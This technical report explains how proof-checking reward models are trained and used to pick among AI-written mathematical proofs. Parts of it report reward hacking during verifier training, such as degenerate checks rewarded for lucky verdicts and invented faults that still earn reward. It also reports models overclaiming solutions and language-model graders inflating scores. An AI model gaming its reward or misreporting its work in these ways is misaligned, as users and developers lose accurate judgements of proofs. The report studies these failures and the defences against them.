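# Using a Proof-Checking Reward Model at Inference to Select or Steer Mathematical Proofs

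## What is a proof-checking reward model, and why is one needed?

A proof-checking reward model, or *verifier*, is a language model that takes a mathematical problem and a proposed proof and returns a verdict or score on whether the proof is correct. A second model, the *generator*, writes the proofs. Since a generator can easily produce many attempts at the same problem, a verifier that could tell good attempts from bad would make an unreliable generator more reliable without training it further.

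The proofs considered here are written in ordinary mathematical language, like those in student homework or journal articles. A formal checker such as Lean, a program that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language, can check them only after they have been translated into that language. Even then, El Louadi (2026) argues in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, the checker can determine whether the derivation is valid but not whether the formal statement matches the intended question.

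The need for such a model has become practical. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release "industrial pollution" and predict that there will not be enough human attention to separate signal from noise. They want proofs to go through human readers rather than more software, but one can accept their premise that expert reading time is scarce without accepting the rest of their argument.

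### Why matching answers does not grade a proof

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is to find all positive integers k such that, for every positive integer n, the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n,0), C(n,1), ..., C(n,n) is divisible by n + 1.

Here is a familiar kind of solution. Odd k fail at n = 2 because the sum is 2 + 2^k, which is not divisible by 3. For n = 1, 2, 3, 4, the results are 1, 2, 5, 14 when k = 2 and 1, 6, 41, 362 when k = 4. These are all integers, so the answer is every even k.

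The answer, "every even k", is correct, but the solution proves only the easy half, the one about odd k. The rest is eight computed cases, which don't settle n = 5, let alone every n and every even k. Anyone who only compares the answer with an answer key will give the solution full marks, but an olympiad grader will deduct marks for the missing proof.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested eleven reasoning models on this problem and the other five from the same contest. The models often asserted patterns from small cases as general facts. On Problem 5, the best average score was 0.3 points out of 7. A more basic difficulty is that some problems have no final answer to match. Problem 1, for example, asks for a proof that a certain number N exists.

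How often a right answer comes with a wrong argument depends heavily on the problems. It is rare on grade-school word problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers from a small Llama model and judged over 90% of them valid. It was much more common in *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a manual study of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist. Solutions with the right answer were fully correct 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini and never for three other models, according to the summary in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

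Those were early reasoning models, and the gap soon narrowed for some of their successors. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had human judges read the arguments behind correct answers to recent competition problems. Requiring a valid proof as well as a correct answer lowered accuracy by 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for o3. The two models had similar final-answer accuracy, so comparing their answers would not have shown this difference. For research-level problems, *IMProofBench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.51 between final-answer scores and human grades for progress on the proof. A correlation of that size is enough to rank models roughly, but it helps little in deciding whether to believe a particular proof.

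### Terms

A *candidate proof* is one of several complete attempts at the same problem. The *base rate* is the share of candidate proofs that are correct before any selection. Suppose that a generator writes 100 candidate proofs, that 20 are correct, and that a verifier gives each one a verdict. The counts are invented:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
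| Wrong proofs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The base rate is 20%. The *true acceptance rate*, the share of correct proofs that the verifier accepts, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong proofs that it accepts, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on wrong ones, is 90%.

*Precision* is the share of accepted proofs that are correct: 18 out of 26, or about 69%. This is the number that matters to someone holding an accepted proof, and it is not a property of the verifier alone. Write b for the base rate, t for the true acceptance rate and f for the false acceptance rate. Then

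precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

Keep the same verifier, lower the base rate to 5%, as a harder problem might, and precision falls to about 32%.

*Best-of-k selection* means drawing k candidate proofs and returning the one the verifier scores highest. If all k are wrong, the procedure still returns one of them. The *oracle ceiling* is the success rate of a selector that always finds a correct candidate when one exists. With N candidates, c of them correct, a random draw of k contains at least one correct proof with probability

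1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k).

If eight proofs are drawn from the hundred in the table, the chance that at least one is correct is about 84%, while picking one of them at random succeeds 20% of the time. A useful verifier's success rate falls between the two.

A verifier can be an *outcome reward model*, which scores a whole solution, or a *process reward model*, which scores each step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both in a way typical of work on problems with numerical answers. Its outcome model takes a question and a response and returns the probability that the response's final answer is correct. Its process model takes the question, the steps so far and the next step, and returns the probability that the next step is correct. When a proof has no final answer to check, an outcome model has to score the validity of the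 entire argument instead. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) is an outcome model in this sense, trained to score whole proofs against a rubric. The verifier in *LeanPRM* (2026) labels individual steps.

Reward models also differ in how they reach the score. The older design is a classifier that returns only a number, while a *generative verifier* writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict. Either design can score whole solutions or individual steps.

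People use verifiers to grade a single proof, to select among several, and to supply the reward for training a generator. Grading requires an absolute judgement of whether the proof is good enough to accept. Selection requires only a ranking, and a mistake does harm only when it puts a wrong proof at the top. Mistakes have wider effects in training, because they can push the generator towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. This report covers selection and *steering*, in which a verifier's scores or comments guide the generator as it writes or revises a proof. It discusses training only where it bears on these two uses.

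### From word problems to proofs

The method began with grade-school arithmetic, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). They collected 8,500 problems, the GSM8K dataset, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier on the labels. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger would have. They also reported two difficulties that persist in the field. Some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, so some labels are wrong. Performance also began to fall when one of their verifiers ranked more than about 400 candidates, which they attributed to the search finding solutions that the verifier wrongly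 scored highly.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label individual steps instead, 800,000 of them across 75,000 solutions. They trained a process reward model on these labels and scored each solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate solved 78.2% of a test set drawn from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and beat selection with the outcome model at every number of candidates tried. The test counted only final answers, but they also make a point that applies directly to proofs, which is that judging a solution without an easily checked answer amounts to finding its first mistake.

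Both of these verifiers returned scores without reasons. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a check of the solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over several written checks, usually 32. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the bundle at $8. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the correct price, $16, and gave the solution 0.0015 because the prices didn't match. On GSM8K, using such a verifier to select solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

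In the same year, Brown and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when selection methods fail to pick correct solutions. They drew up to 10,000 solutions per MATH problem from a small Llama model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried majority voting and two ways of using a reward model to select a solution, and the accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The reward model was an off-the-shelf one rather than a verifier trained for the task, so the result is stronger evidence of how much selection could improve than of the limits of verifiers.

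Petrov and colleagues tested eleven models on the 2025 USAMO, with former olympiad contestants grading every solution out of 7 points. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven scored below 5%, although the leading models of the time rivalled top human contestants in competitions that ask only for numerical answers. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues also tried language models as graders, giving them the marking scheme and a verified solution. Two of the three graders consistently inflated scores, by a factor of up to 22. *Brains vs. Bytes*, from about the same time, found that models did little better than chance at telling correct proofs from clearly wrong ones. So in early 2025 language models could not reliably write olympiad proofs, and although they were the obvious candidates for verifiers, they could not reliably grade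 proofs either.

Both have since improved a great deal. Later in 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5, using a majority vote over five judgements, agreed with human labels on 90.8% of competition proofs, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other (90.4%). By July 2026, researchers had turned to harder mathematics and to running verifiers many times. The pipeline in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), for example, checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check.

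### Is checking easier than proving?

Selection makes sense only if a model can recognise proofs that it could not reliably write. Cobbe and colleagues assumed this, describing verification as generally a simpler task than generation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects this old idea with the difference between recall and recognition in psychology, and with the P versus NP question in computer science, which concerns the difference between finding solutions and checking them. The difference in difficulty can be enormous for numerical problems. Factoring a large integer is hard, for example, but multiplying the factors together is quick. Once an answer key exists, checking a numerical answer means comparing two short strings, however hard the problem was.

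Some of this advantage carries over to proofs. A checker follows an existing argument, so it does not have to invent the construction or find the right induction hypothesis, and it can reject a proof because of one broken step. But a proof in ordinary language is an incomplete certificate because writers skip steps. At every "clearly", the checker must either fill in the missing argument or decide that there isn't one, which is a smaller version of the proving task. In the even case of the USAMO problem, for example, a checker has to know whether going from eight cases to all cases is a routine omission or the whole difficulty. Accepting a proof is harder than rejecting one because every step must hold, and there is no quick test like multiplying factors to check a factorization.

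The measurements are consistent with checking being modestly easier than writing. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three generators check their own solutions step by step. They consistently agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had written correctly. This is weak evidence that checking is easier, because a verifier that labeled every step correct would agree with the annotators on exactly the share of steps that were correct. Exceeding that share means only that the model rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones.

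Better evidence comes from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), which tested four smaller open models and two frontier models as checkers on competition proofs that humans had graded. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than the frontier ones, which suggests that checking a proof takes less ability than writing it. They were also up to about 25% less consistent when judging the same proof repeatedly, so a single verdict from one of them is less reliable than its average accuracy suggests.

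The advantage also shrinks when a model checks its own proofs. Of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested on each other's proofs, three were least accurate on their own. For example, o3 judged its own proofs with 76.9% accuracy and the other models' proofs with 84.8% to 87.8% accuracy. A plausible reason is that whatever led the model to make an error also keeps it from noticing the error when it checks the proof. This is a problem for the cheapest setup, in which one model both writes and checks the proofs.

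In response, some researchers have tried to get the large asymmetry back by changing the problem. They ask for the best constant in an inequality, whether a statement is true, or for an explicit object with the required properties, instead of asking for a proof. A program can then check the answer without anyone having to read an argument.

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what such substitutes lose. The paper's second version, then titled *Proof-RM*, reports an experiment in which one author, who had some olympiad experience but was not a top-level expert, tried to get the answers without proving anything. He took 50 inequality problems from IneqMath, 20 true-or-false statements from DeepTheorem and 10 construction problems from MathConstruct. For the inequalities, he set all the variables equal, or sent some to zero and others to infinity, and read off the result.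 For the statements, he looked for a counterexample and answered "true" if he had not found one within the time limit. For the constructions, he tried tiny cases, or assumed that the unknown function was a polynomial or the unknown set an arithmetic sequence. He answered 84% of the inequalities, 70% of the statements and 40% of the constructions correctly.

These figures deserve unequal weight. Random guessing would get at least 14 out of 20 true-or-false questions right about 6% of the time. Four out of ten constructions is too small a sample to estimate a rate precisely, although a valid construction is harder to guess than a true-or-false answer. The only subject was an author of the paper, who had a stake in the outcome. The inequality result, 42 out of 50, is solid and is enough to show that most of those problems, once converted, no longer require the mathematics they were meant to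 test.

Language models show the same split on the same dataset. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced IneqMath, graded the steps as well as the answers. Larger models found the right answer steadily more often, but the trend was much weaker when the steps also had to be valid. The most common errors were logical gaps, with an average failure rate of 85.0% across models, and generalising from toy cases, at 59.7%.

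## How is such a verifier trained, and who supplies the labels?

If converting proof problems into problems with a final answer loses the mathematical content, a verifier has to learn from actual proofs. Each training example consists of a problem, a proof, and a label marking the proof, or each of its steps, as correct or incorrect. Correct proofs are easy to find in textbooks and competition archives, but people rarely publish plausible wrong ones, so developers generate them with language models and then need a way to label them.

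Four projects have obtained labels in different ways. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited human graders. For ProofVerifier, Yang and colleagues had several language models judge each proof, kept the unanimous verdicts, and had people audit samples. *LeanPRM* took its labels from Lean. *DeepSeekMath-V2* started with experts who scored proofs against a rubric, and later used models to do the scoring, with a second model to check the verifier's criticisms.

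| Source of labels | Amount | Human work | Evidence on noise | Main gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 5,062 proofs, 1,733 of them for training | 13 judges over four weeks | about 5% error per judge | advanced mathematics |
| Agreement among models, with audits | 20,904 proofs | about 100 hours | 94.3% agreement with humans in the parts kept | proofs on which the models disagree |
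| Formal checker | 10,634 proofs | none | "correct" labels clean, "incorrect" labels noisy | theorems without a formal statement |
| Rubric, with a check on criticisms | proofs for up to 17,503 problems | experts at first, none in the last two rounds | good agreement with experts, no figure given | errors that every check misses |

All four projects train the verifier with reinforcement learning. For each proof, the verifier writes a group of checks, eight or ten in the projects that report a number. A program scores each check against the label, and training then makes checks that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The projects differ mainly in where the label comes from and in the rule that turns it into a score.

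### Human graders

Dekoninck and colleagues recruited judges who had all competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. The judges could abstain, and they marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain.

The standard for a correct proof is partly a matter of choice. Under their guidelines, a proof passes if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7, so it can still pass with a small arithmetic slip or an easy missing case. It fails if it calls a difficult step trivial, leaves out heavy algebra, or extends a pattern without proving it. A verifier trained on these labels learns to tolerate small gaps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* would lower the score to 0.5 for the same gaps, and *LeanPRM* aims to mark the first unjustified step as incorrect even if the claim is true. Some of the apparent error when one project's verifier is tested on another project's labels is therefore a difference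 in standards.

The 90.4% agreement between human judges comes from the roughly 10% of proofs that two of them graded. If each judge errs with the same probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p of about 5%. The independence assumption probably flatters the judges. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error that one person overlooks is likelier than average to get past another. When both miss it they agree, and the 90.4% contains no trace of the mistake.

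After the first few hundred proofs, the judges also saw a list of possible faults drawn up by OpenAI's o4-mini, without its verdict on whether the proof was correct. This could have pulled their labels towards the model's opinions, but Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's before and after the lists were introduced.

A fairly small number of such labels can substantially improve a verifier. Training on 1,733 proofs raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 70.7% to 83.8% on other proofs from the same collection. Getting many more labels is difficult. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced another expert-graded collection, with only 435 solutions to 145 problems. About 84% of the problems that Dekoninck and colleagues used are at high-school level, and fewer people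 are qualified to grade proofs as the mathematics gets harder.

### Agreement among models

Yang and colleagues wanted about twelve times as many training labels with little human work. They first varied the proofs in three ways. The problems came from OlympiadBench (olympiad problems plus some from the Chinese college entrance exam), the USAMO, and the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. Most came with official solutions, and the researchers added some solutions written by students. Four models then produced more proofs: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model might write a proof from scratch, rephrase an existing one in its own style, change the wording while keeping the content, or fill in key steps that the researchers had deleted.

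Proofs written from scratch tend to contain invented theorems and botched case analyses, while filling in deleted steps tends to produce subtler errors, because the surrounding text is a real proof. For example, one problem asks for a proof that if all the sides and diagonals of a convex polygon have rational lengths, the diagonals cut it into pieces whose sides are also rational. It is enough to prove this for quadrilaterals, but that reduction needs an argument, which the reference solution gives in a couple of lines. The model-completed proof considers only a quadrilateral and never explains why that suffices. A reader who knows the reduction could easily fill it in without noticing that it is missing.

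To label the proofs, DeepSeek-R1 judged each one three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged it once. The prompts described common errors that are hard to spot and required a detailed report. A proof was kept only if all five verdicts agreed.

Five verdicts can still be wrong when they agree, so people audited the results. Yang and colleagues divided the proofs into slices by problem source, method and generator. One slice held Putnam proofs rephrased by GPT-5-mini. They checked each slice in three stages, with samples growing from 0.5% to 1% to 2.5% of the proofs, and required humans and models to agree at least 75%, 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. They dropped the whole slice if it fell short at any stage.

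The researchers kept 18 of the 30 slices, in which agreement averaged 94.3%. The final training set has 20,904 examples, with 13,901 correct proofs and 7,003 wrong ones. Building it took about 100 hours, which they estimate is less than a tenth of the time needed to grade everything by hand.

The 94.3% is probably a little high, because it was measured on the same audit used to select the slices. The surviving slices averaged 22 unanimously judged proofs in the audit, and a slice with a true agreement rate of 85% would reach 90% on a sample of that size about a third of the time. Unanimity alone was also less reliable than the 94.3% suggests, since humans agreed with only about 86% of the unanimous verdicts across all 30 slices, including the 12 that failed.

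The filtering makes the training set easier as well. In the audited samples, the five verdicts were split on 204 of 861 proofs, or 24%. These presumably include many of the borderline cases and best-hidden errors, and the training set contains no proofs like them. The slice audits had a similar effect. They eliminated seven of the eleven slices made by filling in deleted steps, but only five of the other nineteen, so the method that tends to produce the subtlest errors lost the most data. Over a fifth of the wrong proofs (1,489) are deliberately degenerate, such as very short texts or refusals to solve the problem, and recognising them takes very little mathematics.

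This bias is a problem for a verifier that chooses among a strong generator's attempts, because the danger there is a wrong proof that most models would accept. If all five verdicts on such a proof are positive during labelling, it enters the training set labelled correct, unless the audit happens to remove its whole slice.

A verifier trained this way can still outperform the models that labelled its data, since five agreeing verdicts are more reliable than one. ProofVerifier beat GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Yang and colleagues' own test set, which has human labels and keeps the disputed proofs.

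### Labels from Lean

Lean checks proofs without relying on anyone's opinion. *LeanPRM* avoids translating finished proofs into Lean by having a model write the prose and formal versions together. It started with about 17,800 theorem statements that already existed in Lean. For each one, a Claude model wrote a numbered proof, with every step pairing a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the line of Lean that carries it out.

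The developers wanted the model's mistakes, so they gave it one attempt and never showed it Lean's response. Otherwise it would have repaired the mistakes or given up. They also never asked it for a wrong proof, so the errors are ones it made while trying to succeed.

Lean then checked the formal lines. Steps before the first failure were labeled "correct", and the failing step and everything after it were labeled "incorrect". The verifier trains only on the sentences and their labels.

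One of the theorems states that, for every exponent k of at least 2 and every bound N, there is a number n greater than N that divides the sum of the kth powers of its divisors. Claude tried n = 1. The first three steps passed because they only fixed N, proposed n = 1 and split the task in two. The fourth step failed because it had to show that 1 is greater than an arbitrary N. The fifth step, that 1 divides 1, is true, but it was labelled "incorrect" because it came after the failure.

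Lean can also reject sound mathematics. Another theorem states that 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1 whenever d divides n. Claude's third step correctly used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the Lean line invoked the library lemma for this fact in a form that the installed version did not accept. For such cases, a second model call takes Lean's error message and checks whether the failure is syntactic. If it is, the call may try one repair that leaves the mathematics unchanged. Otherwise, it assigns the error to one of ten classes. Six are mathematical, such as a missing case. The other four turned out to describe problems with the formalisation, such as applying a library lemma in the wrong form.

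The developers tested the labels by having Claude Opus 5 read a sample of proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. They then gave it 30 flagged steps from each of the four formal classes and the two largest mathematical ones. In each formal class it judged between 23 and 28 of the 30 steps sound, so the developers removed every proof whose first failure belonged to one of those classes. After further filtering, 10,634 proofs remained, 6,370 labelled correct and 4,264 labelled incorrect, with 152,005 labelled steps.

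A good deal of noise also remained. Opus 5 judged 13 of the 30 flagged steps sound in each of the audit's two mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds. Based on their shares before filtering, these classes account for roughly half of the incorrect proofs that were kept. If Opus 5's judgements are right, false alarms in these two classes alone are the first "error" in about a fifth of the incorrect proofs. The labelling convention makes this worse, because a false alarm at step 5 of a 14-step proof, about the average length, can put the wrong label on ten steps.

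The figure of 13 out of 30 is uncertain because the samples are small and the judge, Opus 5, was a single model from the same family as the generator. The judge may also have been too lenient. In one proof from the project's test set, step 5 asserts the result of an induction without carrying it out, and Lean fails there, but Opus 5 first flagged a problem at step 6. Some of the steps it judged sound may have similar gaps. The developers say that most of those steps were correct but failed for formal reasons, and that the second model call then misclassified them. Either way, the "correct" labels are much cleaner than the "incorrect" ones, which should push a verifier towards rejecting sound steps.

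Another difficulty was that a verifier could do well by recognising which collection a theorem came from, because NuminaMath-LEAN supplied 3,978 of the incorrect proofs and Lean-Workbook supplied 4,787 of the correct ones. The developers therefore repeated examples of the rarer label within each collection until the two labels were equally common. Lean-Workbook had only 284 incorrect proofs, so each had to appear about 17 times.

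The labels also cover mostly algebra, inequalities and number theory, and all the errors come from Claude. Even so, a verifier trained on them beat one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels on four of five benchmarks, with the same starting model and number of updates. Some of that advantage may come from training on proofs rather than from using Lean, because the human labels cover solutions to problems with final answers, and *LeanPRM* did not compare Lean's labels with a model's labels for the same proofs.

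### From labels to rewards

ProofVerifier is trained with a binary reward that depends only on whether a check's final verdict, true or false, matches the label. A check may run to thousands of words, but poor reasoning that happens to end in the right verdict gets as much credit as careful reasoning. Always answering "true" would earn the reward on two thirds of the training examples.

Yang and colleagues saw this during long training runs. The model developed odd habits such as repetition, which were rewarded whenever the verdict was right and spread until accuracy suddenly collapsed. In one check shortly before such a collapse, the model goes back and forth over the output format, repeatedly writes that it will look for an error, and points vaguely to an "incorrect derivation". It then correctly concludes that the proof is wrong.

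Yang and colleagues address this with a fluency filter. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.1, screens each check for repeated words, loops, hasty conclusions and irrelevant text, and any check with such a fault counts as a failure even if its verdict is right. In one stretch of training, the filter flagged between 0.6% and 2% of checks. Yang and colleagues read about 50 of the flagged checks and agreed with over 96% of the flags. They also read 50 unflagged checks and found faults of this kind in two (4%). That sample is very small, but if about 4% of all unflagged checks are faulty, the filter misses more faulty checks than it catches.

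The filter was still enough to prevent frequent collapses. It added about 20% to the running time and cost $200 for the main run. But it doesn't assess the mathematics, so a fluent check that rejects a wrong proof for a made-up reason earns the full reward.

The length of the checks caused a separate instability. Each update has to combine the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from a whole group of checks, and there are two common ways to weight them. One gives every check the same total weight, so each token in a short check counts for more. With this rule, checks became much shorter late in training and made hasty assertions. The other gives every token the same weight, so long checks dominate. With that rule, checks grew longer and fell into indecision and loops. Yang and colleagues took a weighted average. If a group contains N checks and check i has |o_i| tokens,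 each token in check i has weight

η / (N|o_i|) + (1 − η) / (|o_1| + ... + |o_N|).

Suppose a group has two checks, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 3,000. Each gets half of the total weight when η = 1, while the shorter gets 25% and the longer 75% when η = 0. Yang and colleagues used η = 0.6, which gives 40% and 60%, and found that it kept lengths stable for all three model sizes they trained. They chose the value by experiment, so another dataset may need a different one.

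Step labels allow a reward that is harder to earn by guessing. The reward in *LeanPRM* is

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof that contains an error, R_step = R_c × R_i. Here R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and either counts as 1 if there are no such steps. For a proof without errors, R_step is 1 if the verifier labels every step correct and 0 otherwise. The total is 0 if the verdict contradicts the step labels.

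If the last two steps of a six-step proof are incorrect, a verifier that flags only step 6 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/2, and receives a reward of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Flagging every step gives 0.3, and flagging none gives 0. A lucky rejection therefore receives much less reward than under ProofVerifier's rule. However, a verifier that accepts every step of a correct proof without really checking them still receives the full reward.

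Neither rule tests whether the verifier's stated objection is true. *DeepSeekMath-V2* addresses this problem. Its developers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with fatal flaws. The verifier summarizes any faults and then gives a score s′. If its output has the right format, the initial reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score. A verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing a fault.

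The *meta-verifier* is a model trained to catch this. It reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and rates the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1. The developers trained it on experts' ratings of such analyses, and then multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

An analysis whose only criticisms are imaginary now receives no reward. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier itself produced these ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high ratings from it, so the rise may overstate the improvement.

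The meta-verifier also judges only the faults that the verifier reports. If the verifier reports none and gives a score of 1, its analysis can get the top rating even when the proof contains an obvious error, and only the score term penalises the omission. If a proof deserves 0.5, a verifier that finds no faults and gives it 1 receives a reward of 0.5 (score term) × 1 (analysis rating) = 0.5. A verifier that gives the right score but lists one real fault and one imaginary one receives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The rewards are equal, but the missed fault is the worse mistake for someone who wants to rely on accepted proofs.

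The meta-verifier also let the developers automate the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times. The meta-verifier then assesses each analysis that reports a fault several times, and the analysis is accepted if a majority of the assessments confirm it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are accepted, the proof receives that score. If no analysis that reports a fault is accepted, the proof receives 1. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

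When some checks find a fault and others do not, Yang and colleagues' ProofVerifier pipeline discards the proof, whereas this procedure can keep it with a low score once the fault is confirmed. Harder examples can therefore stay in the training data. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof receives a score of 1 and the next verifier learns to accept it.

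## How does a verifier choose among finished proofs, and how much does that gain?

A trained verifier reads one proof and returns one verdict, so choosing among several candidate proofs of the same problem requires a way to compare them. One way is to score each proof separately and pick the one with the highest score. Another is to show the model two or more proofs together and ask which is best. Repeating either method helps, because a model can reach different verdicts on the same proof.

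### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is the average of several checks, in each of which the verifier marks the proof 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Yang and colleagues run eight checks, so their scores go from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth, whereas the all-accept rule would accept only a proof that scores 1.

With enough checks, the average settles near the probability that the verifier accepts that proof. Suppose it accepts a correct proof 80% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the correct proof ranks first 70% of the time after one check of each, and almost always after 32. If the wrong proof is more persuasive and the verifier accepts it 90% of the time, the correct proof ranks first 45% of the time after one check of each, but only about 13% of the time after 32. Repetition reduces random variation, so it helps when the verifier is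 more likely to accept the correct proof and hurts when it is more likely to accept the wrong one.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) found that selection improved as the number of judgements per proof increased to 32, then levelled off. They also averaged the scores of different judge models, hoping that the models would offset one another's errors, but the average generally did no better than the best single judge. The one exception was an average that included a judge they had trained on proofs from the same collection as the test.

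A verifier can also give points instead of a yes or no. Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO shows what points can record. It concerns a real polynomial P of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term, and a positive integer k smaller than n. Every divisor of P of degree k has at least one zero coefficient, and the task is to prove that P has a nonreal root. The marking scheme in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* divides the seven points as follows:

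- 1 point for reducing the problem to the case n = k + 1;
- 2 points for noticing that, if you delete one root at a time, two of the resulting polynomials must have a zero coefficient in the same position;
- 2 points for deducing that deleting both of those roots leaves a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients;
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots.

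A proof that stops after the second item gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed argument for the last item gets at most 5. Yes-or-no grading marks both as wrong.

The same paper introduces ProofGrader, which asks OpenAI's o3 to mark a proof out of 7 five times and takes the median. The developers checked how well different ways of combining the five marks reproduced the experts' ranking of the proofs for each problem. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.51 for a single run, 0.54 for the median and 0.58 for the mean. Since selection depends only on order, the mean looks like the better choice here. It also leaves fewer ties, because the mean of five whole-number marks can take 36 values and the median only eight.

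### Best-of-k as an average over subsets

To test a selector, researchers collect N graded proofs of each problem and ask how often it would succeed if it saw only k of them. Let M(s) be the verifier's score for proof s, and let G(s) be 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it is not. From each subset S of size k, take the proof with the highest M and look up its G. The best-of-k score is the average over all the subsets:

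best-of-k = (1 / C(N, k)) × Σ G(top(S)),

where top(S) is the highest-scoring proof in S. The result is then averaged over problems. Using G itself as the score gives the oracle ceiling.

Suppose a verifier scores four proofs at 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and only the middle two are correct. A single proof drawn at random is correct half the time. Given two or more of the proofs, the verifier picks the highest-scoring one, so it fails whenever the 0.9 proof is included and otherwise picks a correct proof. It therefore succeeds on three of the six possible pairs and one of the four possible triples, and it always fails when given all four.

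| Proofs drawn (k) | Random choice | Verifier's choice | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Drawing more candidates can hurt even when the verifier is right about nearly everything, because each extra candidate makes it more likely that the sample includes a wrong proof the verifier scores highly. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate proofs are correct, and the verifier scores every correct proof above every wrong one, except for a single wrong proof that it ranks first. Best-of-k accuracy rises to about 83% at k = 13, then falls to 50% at k = 50 and zero at k = 100. Cobbe and colleagues saw a milder decline on word problems beyond about 400 candidates.

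There is a quicker way to calculate the average than listing the subsets. Sort the proofs by score and let G₁ be the correctness of the highest, G₂ of the next, and so on. The proof ranked i is the winner in every subset that contains it and otherwise only lower-ranked proofs, so

best-of-k = (G₁ C(N−1, k−1) + G₂ C(N−2, k−1) + ... + G_N C(0, k−1)) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is 0 if b is larger than a. The top-ranked proof decides a share k/N of the subsets. When k equals N it decides everything, so the right-hand end of a best-of-k curve depends on just one proof per problem. An experiment with 29 problems then amounts to 29 grades, however many hundreds of proofs the experts have marked.

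Selection gains are easiest to compare as the share of the available gap that the verifier closes:

share closed = (verifier − random) / (ceiling − random).

In the example, this is 0 at k = 2, −50% at k = 3 and −100% at k = 4.

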